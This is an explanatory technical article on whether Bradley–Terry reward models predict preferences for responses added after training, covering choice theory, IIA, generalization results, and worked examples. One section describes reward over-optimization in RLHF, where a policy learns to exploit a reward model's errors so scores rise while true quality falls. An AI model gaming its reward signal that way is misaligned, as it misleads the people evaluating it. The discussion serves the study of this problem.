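# Whether Bradley–Terry reward models can predict preferences over responses added after training

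## What a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts about a new response

A Bradley–Terry reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on human choices between responses to the same prompt, and the difference between two scores should give the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying statistical model in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams. Its best-known use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward model to human preferences, then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

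During that second stage, the policy keeps producing responses that no rater had seen when the reward model was trained. A reward model also has to score new responses when a laboratory uses it to rank the answers of a newer language model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues name two approximations on which RLHF rests. The first is that scores for individual responses can replace preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model trained on the collected data generalizes to responses the policy writes later. A further assumption is needed when people choose among more than two responses.

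### From choices to scores

Raters compare responses because absolute scores are unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. The researchers instead had raters pick the best of four responses, which also spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more common format, where a labeler sees two responses and picks the better one.

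Rankings are a third source of pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which about 40 contractors produced the training data and evaluations. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no fixed ordering could match every choice, and a model of such data has to predict probabilities.

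Some vocabulary first. A response option is one candidate answer to a given prompt, and a menu is the set of options a rater chooses from on one occasion; a pair is a menu of two. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, or just r(a) where the prompt stays the same. The Bradley–Terry model is then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring a to b equal r(a) − r(b). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) starts from an older form, in which each option has a positive strength and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The score is the logarithm of that strength. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

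Suppose a prompt has two answers, a concise one, C, and a detailed one, D. If 60% of raters want detail and choose D, and the other 40% choose C, the odds of a rater choosing D are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The model matches these odds when r(D) − r(C) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Training finds such gaps by adjusting the network to minimise the average log loss, which for each comparison is −log P(winner preferred to loser). If the model predicts that a fraction p of raters choose D, its average loss on this pair is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673. Scoring the two answers equally gives a loss of 0.693, so even a perfect fit reduces the loss only slightly when raters split 60–40.

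The loss depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 0 and 0.405 for C and D fit exactly as well as 10 and 10.405. The added constant may differ from prompt to prompt because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence that a response to one prompt is better than a lower-scoring response to another. Developers choose the constant by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a penalty on the squared sum of the rewards, added to the loss for the same purpose. Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the variance at 1. Unlike a shift, dividing all scores by a number changes their differences, so anyone who wants odds from the rescaled scores has to undo the division first.

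### From pairs to larger menus

Choice theorists extend the formula beyond pairs by treating it as a random utility model, in which a rater chooses the option with the highest utility and utilities vary randomly across raters or occasions. The utility of option a is r(a) + ε(a), where the noise terms ε are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose cumulative probability at t is exp(−exp(−t)). The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs.

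Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret the noise as an annotator's personal bias towards a response. On this interpretation, each annotator chooses deterministically, and the only randomness is in which annotator does the rating. The example of C and D has this form, since 60% there is a share of people. Identical raters who each chose the same answer 60% of the time would also produce that figure, and choices between C and D alone, pooled over raters, would not distinguish the two cases.

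For a menu of any size, the calculation takes three steps. Suppose a has utility t. The density of that event is exp(−(t − r(a))) · exp(−exp(−(t − r(a)))), and each other option b has a utility below t with probability exp(−exp(−(t − r(b)))). Because the noise terms are independent, these factors multiply, and the product simplifies to

exp(r(a)) · exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)),

where S is the sum of exp(r(b)) over the whole menu, a included. Integrating over all t, with z = exp(−t) as the new variable, leaves

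P(a chosen from the menu) = exp(r(a)) / S.

This softmax rule gives each option's choice share, which is the fraction of raters who pick it or the fraction of occasions on which people pick it. With two options, it reduces to the formula for pairs. Ziegler and colleagues used it directly to fit their reward model to best-of-four choices (their printed loss lacks the minus sign). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) covers full rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the softmax rule to the whole menu for first place, then to the remaining options for second place, and so on.

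That derivation depends heavily on the noise being independent, which pairwise choices cannot confirm. Suppose half the raters rank three options x, y, z in that order and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every pair splits evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores fits all the pairwise data perfectly. The softmax rule then predicts that each option will get a third of the choices when all three are offered, but x and z would each get half and y would get none.

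InstructGPT's reward model training also relies on a version of this assumption. When labelers ranked nine responses, they judged each pair with seven others in view, but the loss treats each comparison as if they had seen only that pair.

### Where a new response gets its score

There are two ways to store the scores, and only one of them can provide a score for a new response. The simpler way, which can't, is a table with one free number per option. A table works well for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, because each model has been compared many times. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But a new model has no entry in the table, and its score can't be inferred from the existing entries, so it needs votes of its own.

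A table that gives each response its own free score would fail for reward modelling even on the old responses. Sun and colleagues point out that N prompt–response pairs typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared once, with one other response. The log loss then keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

A Bradley–Terry model can score a new response if the score is a function of the response's features. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to Springall, who in 1973 let the score be a weighted sum of known covariates. Fitting the model then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two options' covariates, and the fitted weights can be used to score a new option, such as a team that has not yet played. Reward models apply the same idea to text. In Lambert's account of the standard design, developers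 take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The input is the prompt with the response, so the model can score any text, including text far from anything in its training data, but the score doesn't indicate when that is the case.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Chatbot Arena scores a language model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Findings about Arena therefore do not automatically apply to reward models.

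A frozen model scores new responses with its parameters fixed, while developers retrain a refitted model on comparisons that include those responses. Ziegler and colleagues tried both in RLHF. In their offline runs, they trained the reward model once, on samples from the original language model. In their online runs, they kept collecting choices as the policy changed and retrained the reward model 19 more times. Raters preferred the online policy 71% of the time for summaries of posts in the TL;DR dataset, but preferred the two policies about equally on two tasks of continuing a text in a given style. These figures compare finished policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a frozen model scores new text. According to *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), developers usually alternate between fitting the reward and training the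 policy, with new annotator feedback in each round. The reward model in such a loop is frozen only between refits, while the policy trains against it.

### Four predictions and three premises

"Predicting preferences over a new response" can mean predicting at least four things: its score, its odds against each old response, the share of choices each response gets once the new one is added, or its rank. A frozen Bradley–Terry model computes all four from the same number, so it is easy to overlook that they rest on different assumptions. The argument that these predictions are correct has three premises.

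1. The score premise: the learned function gives the new response the right score, meaning the one that a refitted model would give it, relative to the old responses, after plenty of comparisons with them.
2. The pairwise premise: score differences fix the odds between any two responses, through the same formula for every pair.
3. The menu premise: the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is on offer.

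The pairwise premise implies the product rule, under which the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The menu premise is Duncan Luce's ratio condition, a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bakshi and colleagues make the same distinction and note that votes between two answers can test only the product rule.

| Prediction about the new response | Score premise | Pairwise premise | Menu premise |
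|---|---|---|---|
| Its score | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Its odds against each old response | needed | needed | not needed |
| Choice shares in the enlarged menu | needed | needed | needed |
| Its rank by score | only the order has to be right | not needed | not needed |

An error in the score makes everything below it in the table wrong except, sometimes, the rank. If the network scores a new response 0.2 too high, the predicted odds against every old response are too high by the same factor, exp(0.2) = 1.22, and a true 60% becomes a predicted 65%. The rank stays correct as long as no other response has a score between the true and predicted ones. Refitting can correct the score, but it can't fix a failure of the pairwise or menu premise, because the refitted model still has one number per response and the same two formulas. If the pairwise premise fails, the "right" score is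 also slightly ambiguous, since a refit may give different scores depending on which old responses the new one was compared with.

The rank row also needs a caveat, because ranking by score is useful only if a higher score goes with something people care about, such as winning a majority in each pair. This is a weaker requirement than the full pairwise premise, since the formula can get every margin wrong and still predict the majority's choice in every pair. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to get only the order right, and they propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. The correct order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses. It is less clear that it is enough for the usual RLHF objective, which subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. The size of a score difference then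 determines how much drift it can offset.

Predicting choice shares requires the strongest assumptions. Under the softmax rule, a new response adds its own term to S, so it takes the same fraction of every existing response's share, regardless of which ones it resembles. This is called proportional substitution.

### Two responses added later

The example now includes two more responses, added after the developers trained the model on C and D. The first, D′, rewords D with the same facts at the same length, and all raters find it equal to D. The second, D+, is a near-copy of D, meaning that it differs from D in only a few details. It removes a small fault, such as a wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph. As before, 60% of the raters want detail and 40% want brevity.

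The test for D′ is what share of choices C keeps when raters choose among C, D and D′. The test for D+ is whether one score can match both the odds that raters choose it over D and the odds that they choose it over C.

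## Whether the learned score carries over to unseen responses

A frozen model scores D′ and D+ from their text alone. Whether those scores match a refitted model's depends on what the frozen model learned from other responses.

### How a score reaches a response nobody compared

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, the amount of detail and the number of faults. D has one more unit of detail than C, and both contain one small fault. The 60–40 split then sets the weight on detail at 0.405. It does not determine the weight on faults, because the faults cancel when the model subtracts one score from the other. D′ has the same features as D, so it correctly gets D's score. D+ has one fewer fault than D, so its score depends on the undetermined weight. Estimating that weight requires other comparisons, perhaps on other prompts, in which one response had more faults than the other.

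Real reward models turn each response into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers, instead of using labeled features like these. The language model's earlier training may place a wrong date close to other kinds of error. If it does, comparisons involving those other errors will help to score D+. If a response has features that never varied in the comparisons, the network still produces a score, but human choices did not determine it.

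Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two score functions, f and g, that the network could represent, and write Δf for the gap that f gives to a compared pair. Then calculate

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses the model has to score).

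Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take over all choices of f and g. In the example, two functions that differ only in the weight on faults agree about C and D, so the numerator is zero. If the new responses vary in their faults, the denominator is positive and connectivity is zero. For a table with one free score per response, connectivity is zero when the responses fall into two groups and nobody compared a response in one group with a response in the other, because adding a constant to every score in one group leaves the fit unchanged.

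The bound on the average squared error in score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so halving connectivity doubles the bound. In a test on 16 synthetic items with known scores, researchers varied how often high- and low-scoring items appeared as losers. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

### What the theory guarantees

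Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true score is a smooth function of a known embedding. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding and s is larger for smoother functions. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, halving the bound would take about 2^1025 times as many comparisons. The theorem is therefore reassuring about what happens with unlimited data, but it is almost no help in estimating how many comparisons developers need.

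The guarantee is also an average over pairs like those in the training data. Sun and colleagues assume that the responses in those pairs came from the language model that developers want to align, so the guarantee covers new responses from that model but not responses from another. It is weaker for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred. Mistaking a 50% chance that a response is preferred for 51% changes the score gap by 0.04, whereas mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

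Getting only the order right is an easier goal, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. A model achieves it if it gives the higher score to the truly better of any two responses. Small scoring errors can reverse the order of responses whose scores are close. When Pukdee and colleagues spread their synthetic scores out evenly without changing the order, accuracy improved, especially with few comparisons, and the gain was largest on the closest pairs.

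Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all annotations orders nearly all pairs correctly. However, to guarantee the right order for 80% of pairs, the theorem requires the model to agree with at least 99.75% of the annotations. In the paper's illustration, annotators pick the better of two samples from one language model only about 67% to 84% of the time, depending on how careful they are and how much quality varies. The theorem doesn't cover such data, but a model can still learn the right order from noisy choices, as it does for C and D even though 40% of raters prefer C.

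Real choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and Pukdee and colleagues work out what the model learns when they don't. The expected log loss equals a constant plus an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Training therefore finds the best Bradley–Terry approximation to the pairs in the data, and pairs that nobody compared have no influence on it. The formula holds exactly if winning and losing responses come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" source. Pukdee and colleagues doubt this independence when someone writes the winner by editing the loser, which is how D+ was made from D.

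Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in RLHF the best approximation of the human score on the original policy's responses is generally not the best one on a later policy's responses. If no setting of the network reproduces the human score exactly, this remains true even with unlimited comparisons of the old responses.

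### Accuracy on responses from elsewhere

How much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar responses varies widely between experiments, partly because most experiments change several things at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on one dataset and tested them on others without retraining. They mainly studied learning from a weaker model's labels, but the table gives results for reward models they trained on the original labels, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Each figure is the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score.

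| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. Only part of this drop comes from the change of dataset, because even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. Comparing models on the same test set is fairer, and by that measure training on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 3.8 to 11.7 points. The largest of these losses is about half of the model's advantage over guessing, which would give 50%. The average loss across all the experiments, which include a second family of models and data on harmlessness, was 5.2 points.

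Some of this loss may come from differences between labelers rather than from unfamiliar text. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (word pieces) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, but the prompts and labelers also differ, and GPT-4 rather than people rated the responses in UltraFeedback. If two groups of labelers have different preferences, a model trained on one group's choices will mispredict some of the other's, even for responses it has already seen.

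Pukdee and colleagues ran a similar test with a linear layer on top of frozen Llama embeddings. They trained a version on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested every version on UltraFeedback, using test labels from another reward model. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% after SHP, 74.8% after PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% after HH-RLHF. The last two datasets emphasize safety. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test set, which may explain why it did best of the three outside datasets. But HH-RLHF did worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity and slightly larger score gaps, so these two measures don't fully explain the results.

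Changing only the responses can reduce accuracy too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced certain words in the responses with random ones. Such replacements only crudely approximate responses from a new generator. The survey also cites accuracy drops of up to 7% when implicit reward models, which derive scores from the probabilities of a language model trained directly on preferences, scored another policy's responses.

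A change of generator can also raise or lower a whole group of scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a test using eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own underlying language model slightly higher than other reward models did. Those trained on preference data for Tulu, a family of open models, also tended to favour Tulu's responses. A frozen reward model might therefore underrate a new generator's responses only because the two models are unrelated.

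### When a policy trains against the scorer

In RLHF, the policy's training favors responses that the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates, so the new responses aren't a random sample of unfamiliar text. The result, usually called over-optimization, is that the score keeps rising while human judgments of quality stagnate or get worse. Ackermann and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with a cheaper way to study it. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters, and a smaller reward model learns to imitate it. Researchers can then score the policy's responses with the gold model.

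Ackermann and colleagues later tried to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed by retraining it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce. This requires no new votes. In a toy problem with known scores, the first reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved away, and retraining restored its accuracy near the new policy. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to write summaries. With the gold model as judge, its win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% under standard RLHF and 73.6% under the new method.

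Most of that gain may not come from the improved reward model. The method also changes the drift penalty to penalize distance from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild in the language-model experiments. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair ten thousand times as likely under the new policy counted less than 1% more.

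*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies train faster with a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines language models that act as judges, mainly on creative writing. Judges saved partway through training sometimes trained better policies than later versions did, which suggests that improving a judge's accuracy on fixed data beyond some point can make it worse for training policies.

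Over-optimization isn't inevitable, however. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated whether a policy's answers were correct on tasks with an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. This shows that a reward can remain accurate as the policy changes, but it is weak evidence about Bradley–Terry scores for preferences.

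### Choosing the best of n responses

Picking the highest-scoring of several new responses selects for scoring errors even if no policy is trained against the model. Suppose n responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The errors alone then determine which response scores highest, and its score is too high by σκ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the effect for σ = 0.5. The true chance that raters prefer the selected response to an equally good one with a correct score is always 50%, and the last column gives the chance the model predicts when the selected response's score is too high by exactly σκ.

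| n | κ | Average overstatement | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 78% |

If the responses differ in quality, selection also improves quality somewhat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case and identifies the effect with the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Let t be the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The best-scoring response appears to be tκ better than average, but its expected true advantage is only h²tκ. For example, if true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, then t = 1.12 and h² = 0.8. The best-scoring of 16 responses appears to be 1.97 better than average, but its expected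 true advantage is 1.58.

Unequal errors make the problem worse. Suppose a model scores ten equally good responses, nine of them without error because they are of a familiar kind. The tenth has an unfamiliar style, and its error is equally likely to be positive or negative. It ranks first whenever its error is positive, so it is selected half the time, while a random pick would choose it a tenth of the time. Selection therefore favors the kind of response that the model scores least reliably. If the candidates are all rewordings of one answer, they probably share most of their error, so picking the highest score adds less overstatement. Any shared error still remains when the winner is compared with older responses.

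### Telling a wrong score from a wrong choice rule

Pukdee and colleagues tested which errors more comparisons can correct, using two sets of synthetic choices with the same best-fitting scores. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other didn't. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the typical error in the learned scores from 0.24 to 0.10 when choices followed the model, and from 0.25 to 0.07 when they didn't. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

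Developers can also look for a pattern in the prediction errors across opponents, without retraining. Suppose a frozen model gives C a score of 0, D a score of 0.405 and D+ a score of 0.8. It predicts log-odds of 0.8 for D+ over C and 0.395 for D+ over D. If the log-odds in the votes are 0.5 and 0.095, both predictions are 0.3 too high, and lowering the score of D+ to 0.5 corrects both.

Suppose the votes give D+ log-odds of 0.5 against C but 0.695 against D. The first prediction was 0.3 too high and the second was 0.3 too low, so no single score for D+ can match both results. This could happen if raters are unusually decisive between near-copies. An error in D's score would produce the same pattern, so developers should first check D against C, where the 60–40 split confirms the gap of 0.405. They also need enough votes, because a discrepancy of 0.3 could easily be chance with 100 votes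 but not with 1,600. For an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 with 100 votes and 0.05 with 1,600.

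## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and proportional substitution

A frozen model can score a new response correctly and still mispredict how raters choose, because predicting choices from scores relies on the pairwise and menu premises. Both are versions of what choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the idea that the choice between two options should not depend on a third. Several conditions go by that name, and writers on preference training don't always mean the same one.

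### Three conditions with one name

Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed the ratio condition in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. It compares choices from different menus. If menus M and N both contain a and b, then

P(a chosen from M) / P(b chosen from M) = P(a chosen from N) / P(b chosen from N).

In the running example, the odds of D over C are 1.5 when raters see only those two answers. The ratio condition requires D to get 1.5 times C's share in every larger menu.

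The product rule concerns only pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, credit it to Luce and Suppes (1965) and write it with probabilities:

P(a over b) · P(b over c) · P(c over a) = P(b over a) · P(c over b) · P(a over c).

Each side of the equation is the probability of a circular set of choices, with the left side going in one direction and the right side in the other. Raters may make circular choices by chance, but both directions must be equally likely. Rearranging the equation gives the odds version, in which the odds of choosing a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.

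Kenneth Arrow's condition comes from his work on voting in the early 1950s and doesn't involve probabilities. It applies to procedures that combine many people's rankings into one collective ranking, and it requires the collective order of a and b to depend only on how each person ranks a against b. So if a new option is added and nobody changes their mind about a and b, the collective order of a and b must stay the same.

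The ratio condition and the product rule are easy to confuse because the softmax rule satisfies both. If people only ever choose between two options, the ratio condition cannot fail, because any two options appear together in just one menu, but the product rule still can. The product rule can also hold for every pair while the ratio condition fails in larger menus. This happened with the options x, y and z in the first section, where every pair split evenly but nobody picked y from all three.

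### Luce's theorem

Luce showed that the ratio condition leaves room for only one number per option. The proof is short if every option has a positive chance of winning in every menu. Pick any option o as a reference. Let v(a) be the odds of a over o when people choose between just those two, and set v(o) = 1. Now take any menu M, and add o to it if o is missing. In this enlarged menu, the ratio condition fixes the odds of a over o at v(a) and the odds of b over o at v(b), so the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b). By the ratio condition again, those odds are the same in M itself. The shares in M are therefore proportional to v, and because they add up to 1,

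P(a chosen from M) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over every b in M).

Setting r(a) = ln v(a) turns this into the softmax rule. Conversely, if shares follow the softmax rule, dividing a's share by b's cancels the sum S and leaves exp(r(a) − r(b)), which doesn't depend on the menu. The product rule also follows, because r(a) − r(b) and r(b) − r(c) add up to r(a) − r(c).

Choosing a different reference only multiplies every v by the same constant. The probabilities must be positive because odds relative to an option that nobody picks are undefined.

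The theorem explains much of the rule's appeal. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and without a condition such as independence of irrelevant alternatives, the choice shares in each menu must be estimated separately. With that condition, the odds of choosing each of nine options over the tenth determine the shares in every menu. To predict a new response's share in every menu, the model would need only one well-measured comparison between that response and any old one.

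This economy also makes the rule hard to refute with small datasets. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that choices fit the softmax rule if and only if they satisfy a condition they call the general product rule. They also cover the case where some options in a menu are never chosen. The test uses cycles of options in which each option shares a menu with the next. The product of the choice probabilities along the cycle must be the same in both directions. Suppose people choose from the menu {a, b, c} and from the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither the ratio condition nor the original product rule can be tested on these data. The data could still contradict the softmax rule, for example if people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, but choose b more often than a from {a, b, c}.

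If the menus form no such cycle, any choices will fit the model. The standard example is a star design, in which participants compare every option with the same reference. Preference data with one comparison per response also contain no cycles. They can test the pairwise premise only through features that different responses share, because a neural network can't set each response's score independently.

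### Whether preference training satisfies independence

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) says that current RLHF algorithms rely on models that assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) says that standard RLHF violates it. The papers' different definitions of independence are enough to explain this apparent contradiction. *RLHF and IIA* applies Luce's ratio condition to the formula that turns scores into choices. *Jackpot!* applies Arrow's condition to the whole procedure of collecting preferences, fitting scores and ranking the options.

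An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows that both claims can be true of the same reward model. Five people choose between colours, and three of them prefer blue to red. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores blue higher than red by ln 1.5, the same gap as between D and C. When green becomes available, nobody changes their preference between red and blue. The three who prefer blue rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

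If everyone now compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two. When all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins, as the Borda count does, so the refitted model puts red above blue. Red's score is 0.31 higher than blue's, which means the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

Adding green reversed the order of red and blue, so the procedure violates Arrow's condition. But the refitted model satisfies the ratio condition. Under its scores, red is chosen 1.36 times as often as blue whether or not green is available.

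The reversal could happen only because the choices broke the product rule. The odds are 2 to 3 for red over blue and 3 to 2 for blue over green, so the rule implies even odds between red and green, but red beat green 5–0. If the choices had obeyed the rule, one set of scores would have fitted all three pairs exactly, and adding green would not have changed the gap between red and blue. A frozen model trained only on red and blue would also have kept their order, because adding green doesn't change its existing scores.

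### How a new option takes its share

Under the softmax rule, a new option affects the old ones in a very restricted way. Let P(a) be the share of option a before option c arrives, and let S be the old sum of exponentiated scores. Adding c raises the sum to S + exp(r(c)), so a's new share is

exp(r(a)) / (S + exp(r(c))) = P(a) · S / (S + exp(r(c))).

The share of c is P(c) = exp(r(c)) / (S + exp(r(c))), and the last fraction in the line above is exactly what this leaves over. Therefore

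new share of a = P(a) · (1 − P(c)).

This is proportional substitution. It also follows from the ratio condition without using scores, since the old options must share the remaining probability, 1 − P(c), in the same proportions as before.

*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stata, illustrates this with travel. If driving and walking are the only options and twice as many people drive as walk, their shares are two thirds and one third. A bus service then attracts 25% of travelers. The rule predicts that driving falls to 50% and walking to 25%, so each loses a quarter of its share.

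Under proportional substitution, a new option's features affect how many choices it takes from its competitors in total, but not the proportion it takes from each. Steenburgh (2008) objects to this in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, using the example of a new laptop. A manufacturer who makes the laptop lighter would expect it to compete more with other light laptops, but proportional substitution implies that it draws the same proportion of its sales from each competitor whatever its design.

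Because 1 − P(c) is less than 1, the rule also implies that adding a new option cannot raise the share of any old one. The attraction effect contradicts this, because adding an inferior option sometimes raises the share of a similar, better one.

### The reworded answer

Raters like D and its rewording, D′, equally. The pairwise odds are therefore 1.5 for D over C, 1.5 for D′ over C, and 1 for D′ over D. These odds satisfy the product rule, since 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so a Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs exactly, with a score of 0 for C and 0.405 for both D and D′.

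When raters choose from all three, the softmax rule divides the choices in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 1.5, which gives C 25% and D and D′ 37.5% each. But the 40% of raters who want brevity have no reason to switch from C when a reworded version of the detailed answer is added, and the 60% who want detail split evenly between D and D′. The actual shares are therefore 40% for C and 30% each for D and D′. D′ takes half of D's share and nothing from C, whereas the rule predicts that C and D each lose three eighths of their shares. The odds of D over C fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which violates the ratio condition.

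The prediction gets worse as more equivalent versions of the detailed response, D, are added to a menu containing C. The table gives C's share and the share of each version of D when the menu has several versions.

| Versions of D | C, predicted | C, actual | Each version, predicted | Each version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 40% | 17.6% | 12% |
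| 10 | 6.3% | 40% | 9.4% | 6% |

More pairwise votes would not reveal the problem. Suppose nobody in a second population has a settled taste for brevity or detail, and each rater's utilities for the three responses vary independently, as in the derivation of the softmax rule. Their pairwise choices would also split 60–40, 60–40 and 50–50, but their shares in the menu of three would be the predicted 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish the two populations, so a perfect fit to pairs does not justify predictions for menus.

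Xu and colleagues describe the first kind of population with what they call a dichotomy model. It has two types of rater and two categories of response. Each type of rater prefers one category and chooses at random among the responses in it. In one example, the responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet, and half the people prefer dogs. The softmax rule with equal scores predicts that each word will receive a third of the choices, although adding a synonym for "cat" should not reduce anyone's preference for dogs. The dichotomy model predicts half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the other two words.

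They argue that human preferences over text generally violate the ratio condition, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. They also concede that this flaw is not pronounced in the usual approach, where developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train a policy on its scores. They are right about responses like D′. If raters only see two responses at a time, the menu shares aren't needed, and the scores of 0 and 0.405 are correct. Errors arise when developers fit the softmax rule to choices from larger menus that contain near-equivalent responses, or use pairwise scores to predict such choices.

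### The improved near-copy

Pairwise predictions can also fail, as with D+, the copy of D without its small fault. Suppose raters prefer D+ to D by 90 to 10, because the two are otherwise identical and most people notice the fault. Suppose also that they prefer D+ to C by only 60 to 40, the same margin by which they prefer D to C, because the fault was too small to affect whether anyone wanted a long answer.

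The odds of D+ over C and of D over C are then both 1.5, so the product rule predicts odds of 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 between D+ and D, a 50–50 split. The true odds are 9. If the model instead scores D+ ln 9 ≈ 2.197 above D, and D 0.405 above C, it predicts that D+ beats C 93% of the time instead of 60%. Fitting all three comparisons would require D+ to score both 0.405 and 2.603 above C, which no refit can achieve.

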